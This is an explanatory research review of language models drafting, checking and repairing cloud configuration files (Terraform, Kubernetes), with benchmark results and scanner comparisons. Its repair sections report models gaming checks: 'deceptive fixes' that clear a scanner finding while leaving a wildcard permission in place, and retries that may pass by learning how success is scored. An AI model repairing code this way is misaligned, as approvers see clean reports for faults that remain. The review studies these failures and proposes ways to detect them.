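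When errors overlap in this way, a standard formula gives the approximate number of independent answers to which the models' combined answer is equivalent: n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 on rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 answers from different models equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.7. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, so using a different brand of model is weak evidence that its answer is independent.

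The models in these experiments produced answers, but a checker reviews an existing draft and may catch a mistake it would have made itself. The results are a reason to doubt that checks fail independently, but they do not measure how often a gate catches mistakes.

### Language models as configuration checkers

The most direct evidence about configuration comes from *Large Language Models as Configuration Validators* (2025), in which Lian, Chen and colleagues tested eight models on settings for ten open-source systems. Their tool, Ciri, prompts a model to check a configuration file for mistakes, and includes a few worked examples of sound and faulty files and relevant lines of the program's code. Ciri runs the prompt three times and uses the most common answer, which reduces random variation but cannot correct an error that the model makes every time.

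Claude 3 Opus found 45 of 51 real configuration faults, and running the program's own tests with the faulty values found 41. The model took under a minute per file, while the tests took between 20 minutes and nearly four hours. But the collection contained no correct files, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 51 out of 51.

A second collection held 429 sound files and 429 with one planted fault each. The average precision (the share of flagged files that really were faulty) and catch rate that Lian and colleagues report imply roughly these results:

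| Model | Faulty files flagged | Sound files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 49% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85% | 28% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 66% | 21% |

Claude 3 Opus, which did best on the real faults, would have rejected about half of the sound files. Without the worked examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged nearly every file, sound or faulty.

Whether such rates are tolerable depends on the proportion of faulty drafts. In the earlier illustration, with 300 faulty drafts in 1,000, Claude 3 Sonnet would catch 255 and wrongly reject about 200 good ones. If the drafting model improved until only 100 in 1,000 were faulty, the same checker would catch 85 and wrongly reject about 255, so three out of four rejections would be wrong. A checker therefore needs a lower false-alarm rate as the drafts improve.

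Ciri's results also varied by the kind of fault. Lian and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 1, deducting for both missed faults and false alarms. The average was about 0.8 for malformed values and numbers out of range, but about 0.3 for settings that conflict with one another or do not belong to the installed version. In one missed case, a file set how often to renew login tokens while secure login was switched off, so the setting had no effect. *On Automating Configuration Dependency Validation via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) likewise describes language models as still inaccurate at checking settings that depend on each other.

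Ciri was best at catching malformed and out-of-range values, but a schema check or a simple range rule already catches many of these. Ciri is more useful where nobody has written such rules, and Lian and colleagues note that even mature projects leave many settings without a validator. The models were better at finding faults in settings that people often discuss online, but they also raised more false alarms about them. They might therefore do worse on a company's private settings, which appear nowhere online, than these results suggest.

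All eight models are now old, and the planted faults followed fixed recipes instead of coming from a drafting model. Newer evidence concerns program code and hardware designs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware modules. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models often judge correct code to violate its requirements. If configuration follows the same pattern, missed faults may now be a smaller problem than false alarms for a model checker, and the false alarm rate will depend heavily on which model is used.

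### The same model, a different model or fixed rules

The easiest second check to add is a review by the model that wrote the draft. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of its own work, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. Reviewing in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced the draft, worked better than reviewing a second time in the original session, but not significantly better than reviewing once there. The updated version of the paper withdraws the larger advantages reported in an earlier version. On this evidence, starting a fresh session does little to change which errors the model can detect.

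Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, added reviewers from other companies. One fresh-session review by Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 and missed 65. They would have missed about 54 if their catches had been independent and 86 if they had overlapped completely, so their catches overlapped only partly. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found only 64 errors.

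This does not prove that the difference between the models caused the improvement. On the pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that chance could explain. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The results also depend on an automatic matcher, which nobody had checked by hand, to decide which errors a review had found. The records of Claude's reviews cannot be verified against its original output, and Claude's results varied widely between runs.

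Reviewers from other companies also sometimes wrongly claimed that a feature or tool in the draft did not exist, perhaps because the reviewing model had never encountered it. For configuration, a schema check with the current list of fields immediately shows whether a field exists.

The choice of reviewer can matter more than having one. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and review each other's work. The reviewer could not run the program, and it returned either the original or a corrected version. These are the shares of programs that passed the hidden tests:

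| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. No combination of writer and reviewer did better than the stronger model writing alone. A reviewer in a gate should therefore raise objections without editing the draft. If it does edit, the new version has to go through every check again. This evidence comes from programming contests and may not carry over exactly to configuration, but in either setting a reviewer that can rewrite a sound file can damage it.

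Combining models from different vendors still brings some benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which mixing vendors made failures less alike, although reliability improved by less than half of what would be expected if the models failed independently. The gain also depended strongly on the choice of models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring directly how much the models' failures overlap, and doing so again whenever a model changes.

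Rule-based code differs from a drafting model more than another language model does. It gives the same result every time, and a persuasive but wrong explanation in the draft has no effect on it. But it checks only what someone thought to write down. Lian and colleagues found that tests that run the real program can expose problems in the surrounding environment that Ciri cannot, such as a missing file. Ciri found faulty values that passed the tests because the program had silently replaced them with defaults. Of the 51 real faults, the model missed six and the tests missed ten. Using both would have missed between none and six, depending on how those misses overlap.

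Fixed rules suit whatever an organisation can state exactly, and a model suits questions that are hard to put into rules, such as whether two settings work against each other or whether the draft answers the request. A capable model from another developer is the better choice, with a fresh session of the drafting model as a fallback. Until the organisation has measured how often the model raises false alarms on the organisation's own correct configuration files, the model should advise the approver and not block candidates by itself. People should also write the rules, or at least review them, because if the drafting model writes them, a misunderstanding in the draft may reappear in the rule meant to catch it.

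## Benchmark tests of generated configuration against automated checks

A benchmark gives models a fixed set of tasks and scores their answers automatically. Benchmarks for generated configuration usually score in stages that resemble the automated part of a gate: a schema check, then a dry run or a real deployment, then tests of whether the configuration does what was intended or is secure. The results show what share of drafts passes each stage, for particular models and tasks.

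### Schema check, dry run and intent rules

Kon and colleagues published an early benchmark, IaC-Eval, in 2024, with 458 requests for Terraform files. GPT-4 met 19.36% of them, compared with 86.6% of the tasks in a Python programming test. SWE-InfraBench, by Tarasova and colleagues, has 100 editing tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of 20 models, solving 34% on a single attempt. It passed 53.1% of the individual tests, but a task counted as solved only if every test passed. Much newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

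*IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) points out that IaC-Eval's single score also doesn't show why drafts fail. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) adapted IaC-Eval into 186 tasks and recorded where each draft failed. Each draft went through Terraform's schema check, then its dry run, then rules written for that task to test whether the file matched the request. Three models each attempted every task once, including Qwen 7B, a small model that can run on a company's own hardware.

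| Drafts remaining | Qwen 7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| After the schema check | 42 | 110 | 158 |
| After the dry run | 35 | 95 | 144 |
| After the intent rules | 26 (14.0%) | 77 (41.4%) | 116 (62.4%) |

Of the drafts that failed at any stage, the schema check stopped 90% of Qwen's, 70% of GPT-4o's and 40% of GPT-5.4's. The check was the same for all three, but the stronger models made fewer of the mistakes it detects, so a larger share of their failures was left for the later stages. If an organisation switches to a better drafting model, its schema check may therefore catch a smaller share of the faults. About 81% of the drafts that reached the last stage passed it for both GPT models, though GPT-5.4's drafts there probably included more of the difficult tasks.

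Jouini also let GPT-4o look up documentation and retry up to three times after an error, which raised its pass rate to 84.4%. Of the 29 drafts that still failed, 8 failed the schema check, 7 the dry run and 14 the intent rules.

Most of these 29 rejections were probably false alarms. Eleven of the 14 intent failures disappeared when Jouini showed the model the rules, which required internal names, such as "example", that the requests had not mentioned. Jouini attributes the other three to defects in the rules, and the seven dry-run failures to a test environment that lacked a program archive the drafts referred to. Only the eight schema failures were clear faults in the drafts.

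Generated configuration can also be rejected for breaking a company's own rules if nobody gives those rules to the model. Including them in the model's instructions would avoid many of these rejections, although the configuration might then follow the wording of a rule without serving its purpose.

### Deployment to a real cloud

Zhang and colleagues deployed the drafts in their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, to Amazon's cloud because a dry run can miss obstacles on the provider's side. The benchmark has 153 CloudFormation tasks covering 58 services. Its reference solutions average 155 lines, compared with 42 in IaC-Eval. Each draft had to pass a formatting check and a schema check and then deploy in an otherwise empty account. The drafts came from six OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek models dating from 2024 and early 2025.

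On the first attempt, an average of 24.6% of drafts deployed, ranging from 20.8% for o3-mini to 30.2% for Claude 3.5. Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed to deploy. A gate that relied on the schema check alone would have passed all of these failing templates to the next person or system.

Templates written by people often fail these tests too. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from about 900 published templates. Of the 850 that were short enough to use, 465 passed the schema check, and deployment testing cut those to 200. Many of the 265 removed by deployment testing presumably relied on networks or other resources in their authors' accounts. Testing in an empty account may have lowered the models' scores for the same reason.

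Some of the early rejections were for trivial errors. The five most common errors included an unnecessary text function and extra spaces inside brackets, both of which Amazon's cloud would normally accept. Most of the extra spaces came from o3-mini, which kept adding them even after receiving the error message.

IaCGen, the researchers' feedback tool, returned failed drafts to the model. At each stage, it named only the failed check for up to two rounds, then supplied the full error message for up to four more. Average deployment success rose to 51.6% within five attempts and 74.8% within fifteen. The models differed widely within fifteen attempts, with Claude 3.5 reaching 95.5% and GPT-4o 55.2%. Keeping the whole conversation in the model's instructions also helped, because without it Claude 3.5 often reintroduced errors it had already corrected.

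All six models exceeded 90% only after the researchers added human help and allowed up to 25 attempts. The help came from a cloud engineer who had the reference solution and could tell the model exactly which line to add. An organisation drafting something new has no reference solution, so it should not expect the same result from its own engineers' comments.

The feedback was about whether a template would deploy, which is a weak test of whether it does what the request asked for. For a random sample of 51 tasks, an engineer listed the resources and settings each request called for. The final drafts contained all the required resources in 58.8% of cases, all the required settings in 40.5%, and both in 25.2%. Some of the mismatches may concern details the request left open, as in Jouini's tasks, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many.

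### When a missing value is a fault

The most common error in DPIaC-Eval was a parameter without a value, which accounted for 14.7% of all errors. For example, a model would leave a blank for the name of an existing network, but the account was empty and had no network to name. In a company that already has a network, a model could be right to leave the blank rather than create a second network.

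The same question affects a larger set of drafts. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, gave seven models 17 scenarios involving storage, encryption keys and networks on Amazon's cloud. Each scenario had six versions of the instructions, and each model made five attempts at every version, for 510 drafts per model. These are the results for the three closed models, which customers can use only through their makers' services:

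| Model | Passed the schema check | Of those, passed the dry run | Passed both, of all 510 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 435 (85.3%) | 318 (73.1%) | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 410 (80.4%) | 363 (88.5%) | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 401 (78.6%) | 303 (75.6%) | 59.4% |

The paper calls the second model Claude Opus 4, but the identifier it lists, claude-opus-4-5, is for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 did best on the schema check and worst on the dry run, so comparing the models on either check alone would be misleading.

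Across all seven models, 413 drafts passed the schema check but failed the dry run. Of these, 346 failed because they declared a variable without giving it a value, which Terraform needs to compute a plan. Many teams keep these values in a separate file so that one definition can serve both a test system and production, but the benchmark supplied no such file.

An example file in the researchers' instructions made these failures more common. Half of the drafts came from instructions that included this file, which was written in a reusable style with variables. The models copied that style, which suits a larger project, and the number of drafts that passed the dry run fell by 37 for Claude, 51 for Gemini and 52 for GPT-5.4, out of 255 each.

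Whether a blank is a fault depends on who was supposed to fill it. A blank retention period is a fault if the compliance officer asked for 365 days, because the model has omitted part of her request. A blank billing code is fine if the company's pipeline adds the code.

If the 346 blanks are not counted as failures, 67 of the 2,132 drafts that passed the schema check failed the dry run, or 3.1% instead of 19.4%. The true failure rate is probably between the two, because a missing value can stop Terraform before it reaches other errors. A company can find out by giving the dry run the same value files that production uses.

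### Security scanners and their disagreements

To assess security in DPIaC-Eval, Zhang and colleagues ran Checkov, an open-source scanner, on the templates that had deployed. On average, the templates passed 75.3% of the rules Checkov applied, but only 20.2% of templates passed every rule. That 20.2% includes templates to which no rule applied, which pass automatically, and excluding them lowers the figure to 8.4%. The paper also gives 9.0% in one place, without explaining the difference.

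The two scores are compatible because the chances of passing each rule multiply. If a template faces nine independent rules and has a 75.3% chance of passing each one, it passes them all about 8% of the time. A gate that blocks a draft for any violation passes or fails the whole template, so the 8.4% score is closer to what its users would experience. The per-rule score better indicates how much work a typical draft still needs.

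Neither figure shows how dangerous the violations were. Vargas and colleagues ran two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on every draft that passed the schema check. They counted every Checkov finding but only Trivy findings of medium severity or above. The instructions came in three versions: one did not mention security, one gave general security advice, and one named the scanners' rules and the settings they required.

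With the most detailed instructions, 31 of Claude's 134 drafts passed Checkov (23.1%) and 124 passed Trivy (92.5%). When the instructions did not mention security, none passed Checkov and four passed Trivy. The gap between scanners was even wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2 of 106 drafts passing Checkov and 84 passing Trivy. GPT-5.4 did worse on Trivy with the detailed instructions than with the general advice, because it attempted more elaborate designs and made mistakes connecting their parts. WizardCoder, an open model, passed the schema check on 77.8% of its drafts, but none passed Checkov with the detailed instructions.

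Checkov's two most frequent findings were that a file store did not send notifications when its contents changed or keep a copy in another region. Both features can be useful, but a second copy costs money, and a store of marketing brochures may need neither. The third most frequent finding, a network without traffic logs, is more likely to matter in an investigation after an attack. A company that blocks drafts on Checkov's default rules would reject most of Claude's drafts, many of them for lacking features the company did not want.

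Vargas and colleagues recommend scanning with several tools, but in their data, every draft generated with the detailed instructions that passed Checkov also passed Trivy. Adding Trivy as a second blocking check after Checkov would therefore have stopped no more of these drafts. Trivy might still have helped engineers decide which of Checkov's rejections to deal with first.

Checkov misses some faults that Trivy catches. In *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) tested ten scanners on files with known faults, written for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. They drew up 79 security recommendations, most of them from published guidelines, and wrote 241 files that each broke exactly one. With default settings, the scanner KICS covered 54.4% of the recommendations, Trivy 53.2% and Checkov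 38.0%.

Checkov was thus stricter than Trivy on Terraform drafts but covered less on Kubernetes files. The file types may explain the difference, since a scanner can have many rules for one and few for another. The number of drafts a scanner rejects does not show how many kinds of fault it can find. All three scanners also missed a large part of a list of items that experts considered worth checking, so a clean scan of a Kubernetes file leaves many possible faults untested.

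### Comparison with files written by people

High rejection rates for model-generated files would matter less if human-written files were rejected as often. Shaw's *Compared to What?* (2026) ran Checkov, Trivy and KICS on 1,196 model-generated drafts and 634 human-written templates. The drafts came from 12 model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each given the same 100 scenarios.

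The human-written templates had a median of one finding per resource (an item such as a server or a file store), so at least half of them would have failed a gate that allowed no findings. Part of the models' low pass rate on scanners is therefore due to the strict standard rather than to machine authorship.

The models still did worse when Shaw compared files with similar numbers of resources, which was necessary because small files of either origin have more findings per resource. In this comparison, every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human templates. The ratio was 4.9 for files with a single resource and 1.4 for files with twenty or more, though chance could explain the difference in the larger files. Shaw warns that reviewers tend to check short files least carefully, even though the gap was widest there.

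The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because 52 of the 100 scenarios explicitly asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open remote-login port, and a model that complied received a finding. Without those scenarios, the configurations still ranged from 2.40 to 3.87 times the human level. Lokesh Chauhan, the developer of the repair framework IaC-Guard-V, classified the scenarios independently and obtained a range of 2.48 to 4.21. Only 15 scenarios by Shaw's count, and 10 by Chauhan's, left security entirely to the model, which is too few to show how secure its drafts are by default.

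Second, people had not written their templates for the scenarios given to the models. Many of the templates were curated examples from public collections, which may be tidier or more minimal than what a company's engineers write under pressure. A fairer test would give engineers and models the same requests. Until someone runs that test, the results support the claim that automated checks report more findings in models' files than in published human examples, but they don't show that a particular company would be safer without a drafting model.

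Extended reasoning did little to close the gap. With it turned on, Claude Opus 4.6's findings per resource fell by about 13% on simple tasks. But the model used a median of only 29 tokens (fragments of words) for reasoning on those tasks, so the result does not show what longer reasoning would achieve.

Shaw's results also show how much schema pass rates depend on the tasks. The leading models passed the schema check on only 27% to 35% of drafts, whereas GPT-5.4 passed on about 85% in both Jouini's tests and those of Vargas and colleagues. Shaw's complex scenarios covered four configuration formats and produced drafts averaging about 50 resources. A company that mostly makes small edits to Terraform files cannot infer much from a pass rate on drafts of that size.

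### Results for newer models

The most recent evidence on drafting comes from *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 136 tasks in which a model must configure an application to run, report its own health and raise alarms when something breaks. The model can run commands and test its work before submitting it. The benchmark then discards the running system and rebuilds it from the submitted files alone, so manual fixes missing from those files earn no credit.

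Seven models made one attempt at each task, for 952 attempts in all:

| Stage | Attempts remaining |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 952 |
| Built successfully | 900 |
| Started and stayed ready | 790 |
| Behaved correctly | 693 |
| Also met the written specification | 639 (67.1%) |

Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 75.0% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 72.8% and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 69.9%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The seven models tested were mostly mid-range, and stronger ones would probably score higher. For example, Claude Opus 5 solved four of the ten tasks that none of the seven had solved, although it worked on earlier versions of those tasks.

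Only 52 of the 313 failures occurred while building the files. Another 97 attempts produced a system that started and stayed up but behaved incorrectly. Some behaviour tests were demanding; for instance, an alarm had to go off when the benchmark caused a fault and stay silent while the system was healthy. A gate that checked only whether the system started would have passed these 97 attempts, along with the 54 that behaved correctly but broke the specification, for example by running with administrator rights.

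The models solved 82.0% of the tasks that began with a broken configuration and 51.3% of those that required a new one. The two groups contained different tasks, so the starting point may not account for the whole gap. On a subset of 25 tasks, a junior engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 solved 23, while the model alone solved 18. This only weakly suggests that human direction helps, because the comparison involved one engineer, who worked with a better interface than the model had alone.

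*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on a related job, operating live systems instead of drafting files. The 12 tasks included recovering a crashed server and setting up a storage cluster. Claude Fable 5 had the best average score, 89.2%, but completed only 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. Across all 18 configurations of agent and model, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on immediate function, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last (for example, through a restart), and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. A trial deployment in a gate could check both durability and cleanup with little extra work, by restarting the system once and listing what the change left behind.

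### Why a pass rate is not a catch rate

None of these pass rates shows how many faulty drafts a gate would stop. A pass rate mixes three quantities: the share of drafts that are faulty (p), the share of faulty drafts that the checks catch (c), and the share of sound drafts that they wrongly reject (f):

pass rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c)

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 drafts pass. Each of these situations would produce that result:

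| Faulty drafts | Faulty drafts caught | Sound drafts rejected | Faulty drafts released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 100 |

The gate is perfect in the first case, catches half of the faults in the second, and is worse than having no gate in the third. A benchmark cannot distinguish these cases because it counts every draft that passes the last check as correct.

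A benchmark with several stages provides some information about its early stages. The 42.7% deployment failure rate in DPIaC-Eval shows that a schema check misses many faults that deployment exposes. The benchmarks provide no comparable information about the last stage, and they don't include a human approver.

Measuring a catch rate requires drafts whose faults are known independently of the checks. Krieger and colleagues planted faults in their drafts, which works well for comparing scanners but may not reproduce the mistakes a drafting model makes. Ding and colleagues tested their own checks in a similar way. For each task, a correct solution had to pass, and three worthless submissions had to fail: the untouched starting files, a mechanical copy of the specification, and a generic program that only answered requests.

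This precaution was necessary because, in a pilot version, the specification revealed 58 of the 61 values that the hidden checks tested for, and the mechanical copy solved the tasks outright. The researchers also tried a health probe that always reports success. It passed the readiness check, but the later checks caught it.

An organisation can test its own gate in a similar way by having engineers examine random samples of both accepted and rejected drafts, without relying on the checks' verdicts. Suppose the gate accepts 800 of 1,000 drafts and rejects 200. If the engineers find faults in 5% of the accepted sample and 90% of the rejected sample, the gate missed about 40 faulty drafts and caught about 180, a catch rate of about 82%. The engineers would need to repeat the test whenever the drafting model changes.

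## Repair experiments in which the model is told which check failed

A benchmark counts a draft that fails a check as a failure, but a working pipeline usually sends it back to the drafting model with the error message, which may name the line, the field and the rule. This saves engineers a lot of routine correction. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this kind of feedback roughly tripled the deployment rate.

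A model told which check failed may keep changing the file until the check passes without fixing the fault. Suppose a scanner rejects 100 faulty drafts, and 80 of them pass after feedback. If 16 of those 80 still contain the original fault, the scanner now misses 16 faults it had caught before, and the approver sees a clean report for each.

Researchers who study automatic program repair say a patch overfits when it passes the tests available during the repair but is still wrong. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of ten repair tools in which most of the patches overfitted.

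### Removing a finding in one attempt

In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) looked for the same problem in configuration. They gave three models Terraform files in which the scanner Checkov had found a security weakness, and collected 96 repairs from each model, 288 in all. For each model, 68 of the files came from real projects on GitHub and 28 contained a single fault that the researchers had planted. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. Each model received the file, the finding and a request for a minimal patch, without an explanation of the rule's purpose, and had only one attempt at each repair.

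These are the results for Gemini, the study's main model. Each test covered all 96 repairs, so the rows are not successive stages:

| Test | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| The flagged finding was gone | 80 (83.3%) |
| A full scan reported no findings | 10 (10.4%) |
| Schema check | 87 (90.6%) |
| Dry run | 38 (39.6%) |
| Plans before and after the repair could be compared | 37 (38.5%) |

The two low figures look worse than they are. The model was told to fix one finding and leave unrelated resources alone, so a file that started with five findings should still have had four after a correct repair. Terraform also could not produce a plan for many of the real-world files in the test environment, even before the repair, because it could not load components they depended on. The dry run succeeded for 24 of the 28 files with planted faults but only 14 of the 68 real ones.

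Human judges then examined the 37 repairs with comparable plans. All 23 repairs of planted faults were genuine. Of the 14 real-world repairs, three were genuine, one did not remove the finding, and ten (71.4%) removed the finding but left the weakness in place. Alsaid and colleagues call these ten "deceptive fixes", although they had no evidence that the model meant to deceive. GPT-4o produced nine such repairs out of 14, and Claude produced eight.

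With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate of deceptive repairs runs from 45% to 88%. The 14 may also be unrepresentative. When the researchers added supporting files so that more plans would run, the number of comparable real-world repairs rose from 14 to 45. They report judging 31 repairs under these conditions and found 28 genuine and none deceptive. If those 31 are the additional cases, as the difference between 45 and 14 suggests, the overall rate is 10 in 45, or 22%.

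A more serious doubt concerns what the judges were looking at. Nine of the ten deceptive fixes involve one check, CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a test for overly broad permissions. Checkov's own index lists that identifier as a test for whether a private network keeps traffic logs, and the rule with the matching number in Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* also concerns traffic logs. The researchers may have printed the wrong identifier, and the nine judgments could then still be right. But some of the other figures are also inconsistent. For example, they report that 85.7% of Claude's eight deceptive fixes introduced a new finding, and no whole number out of eight gives that percentage. The 71.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often this happens, and the study is more useful for its account of how it can happen.

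Alsaid and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Low, Cheh and Chen, in which GPT-4 cleared 84.7% of Checkov's alarms, but 20.4% of the apparent successes either failed a schema check or did not address the actual fault.

### How a wildcard permission survives a repair

In a cloud permission, an asterisk is a wildcard that stands for everything. Here is one of the cases from *TerraProbe* in simplified notation, with an invented store name:

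```
Before the repair
  allow  every storage action  on  *

After the repair
  allow  reading files         on  audit-logs
  allow  every storage action  on  *
```

The original line lets a program read, change or delete files in every store in the account. The repaired version adds a narrow permission above the old one but leaves the old one in place. Amazon's cloud adds permissions together, so the program can still do everything it could before. A check that examined only the first statement would pass this file. The schema check and the dry run would pass it too, because both versions are valid Terraform.

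A real repair would delete the second line, but that requires knowing which stores the program needs, and neither the file nor the finding necessarily contains that information. A model that is told to make the finding disappear but cannot find out what access the program requires has an obvious reason to keep the old permission, because deleting it might break the program.

Alsaid and colleagues state that these ten repairs passed all five of their tests. That can't be right for the full scan, because nine of them introduced a new Checkov finding. A pipeline that compared the scans before and after each repair would have flagged those nine, as well as 10 of the 23 genuine repairs of planted faults.

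A more specific test searches the plan for any permission that still applies to everything. The researchers report that a short filter of this kind catches all nine wildcard cases, but they wrote it knowing those cases. It also does not distinguish statements that grant access from statements that deny it, so it would raise some false alarms. They also recommend a policy simulator, which works out what access the permissions give, however the file arranges them. It would take even less work to state the rule's purpose in the feedback, for instance that no program may have access to every store. They propose testing this but have not done so.

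### Repair with feedback and retries

Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, tested what happens when the model gets further attempts. The experiment used 70 faulty files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, each chosen for a different Checkov rule. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick each repaired every file in three ways, for 630 runs:

- With a plain request, the model had one attempt to fix the security fault, without being told which rule the file broke.
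- With a detailed request, it had one attempt but received the rule, its description and the affected lines, and had to answer in a fixed format.
- With retries, it started from the detailed request. If the repair failed, it received the failed version and Checkov's output, and could try up to two more times.

A repair counted as verified if the file could be parsed, the original rule no longer failed anywhere in it, and no new rule failed. These are the shares of Terraform files with a verified repair:

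| Model | Plain request | Detailed request | With retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

The Kubernetes files were easier to repair. Both Claude models repaired all 20 with every method, while Maverick repaired 45% with the plain request, 95% with the detailed one and 100% with retries.

One of the Terraform files shows feedback working as intended. It defined a template for servers whose disks were not encrypted, and the rule required encryption. Sonnet's first attempt changed a different setting:

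```
What the model changed
- associate_public_ip_address = true
+ associate_public_ip_address = false

What the rule required
+ root_block_device {
+   encrypted = true
+ }
```

Removing the servers' public address looks like a security improvement, so a hurried approver might have accepted the change. But it would have cut off anyone who needed to reach those servers from the internet. Checkov still reported the unencrypted disks, and given that report, the model added the encryption on its second attempt.

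Checkov's disk-encryption rule would be hard to satisfy without fixing the fault, because the setting it looks for is the one that encrypts the disk. With permissions, the danger lies in the combined effect of several statements, which a check on the text of one statement can miss. The risk of a false repair therefore depends on how closely a rule matches its purpose. In Chauhan's results, retries produced verified repairs for 97% of the missing-encryption faults and 71% of the over-permissive access faults, and the first figure is probably more trustworthy.

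Surprisingly, the detailed request did worse than the plain one on Terraform. Chauhan suggests that naming one resource led the models to overlook the same fault elsewhere in the file, and that the answer format, which required the whole file as a single string, caused other errors. The experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The first explanation would also affect how to interpret the gain from retries. Checkov's developers wrote these files to test their scanner, and many contain several deliberately faulty resources. A model that correctly repaired the one resource named in its instructions would fail if another resource still broke the same rule. Some second attempts may therefore have succeeded because the model learned how the experiment counted success, rather than because it corrected a bad repair.

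### The same scanner for feedback and scoring

In Chauhan's experiment, Checkov supplied the test files, the feedback and the score. A repair that passed Checkov but left the weakness in place would count as verified. The 68% to 92% figures are therefore the rates at which repairs passed Checkov, and the share that fixed the weakness could be lower.

The definition of a verified repair would also accept other bad repairs. If a model deleted the faulty server from the file, the file would still parse, the original rule would no longer fail, and no new rule might fail. Chauhan measured how much of each file the models changed, but a large change did not disqualify a repair. With retries, the median Terraform repair changed a number of lines equal to 11% to 15% of the original file's length, so the models did not usually delete large parts of the file. The test for new faults also compares only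 the names of the failing rules. If one store in a file already lacked encryption and the repair removed encryption from a second store, the list of failing rules would stay the same.

Chauhan names a panel of several scanners and human evaluation of the repairs as future work. Until someone does this, his results are compatible with those of Alsaid and colleagues. Of the two experiments, only Chauhan's allowed retries, and it lacked an independent test of the outcome, such as the human judges that Alsaid and colleagues used. Feedback doubled the pass rate for Opus, but it is quite possible that some of the additional passes are false.

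### How many retries help

Most of the benefit comes from the first retry. Opus repaired 17 of the 50 Terraform files on its first attempt, another 28 on the second and one more on the third. Across the three models, the third attempt added about two percentage points. Retries can also do harm. Sonnet repaired three files after a plain request but failed to repair them when it had feedback, while 15 files were repaired only with feedback. Cost is hardly a constraint, since a verified repair by Opus with retries cost about five cents.

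Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, followed a much larger set of 5,968 sequences of Terraform drafts through up to five rounds of repair. The drafts came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, both old models, which received feedback from a schema check and Checkov.

| Repair round | Drafts scanned | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 2,649 | 73.2% |
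| 1 | 3,151 | 74.7% |
| 2 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| 3 | 1,878 | 83.1% |
| 4 | 1,393 | 83.4% |
| 5 | 1,029 | 82.6% |

Agyekum and Santos sensibly recommend stopping after the third round, but the small drop in the fifth round does not prove that further repair does damage. Drafts left the experiment once they passed every check, so the later rows cover a shrinking group of difficult cases.

Comparing each draft with the next version gives better evidence of damage. In 13.8% of the sequences, a check that passed in one version failed in the next. This count is too high, because a file often contains several resources to which the same check applies. If one store passes and another fails, both before and after the repair, the method records a new failure although nothing has changed. A stricter count, which requires the check to pass for every resource before the repair and fail for every resource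 after it, gives 3.3%. That is too low, because it leaves out a repair that removes encryption from one of two encrypted stores.

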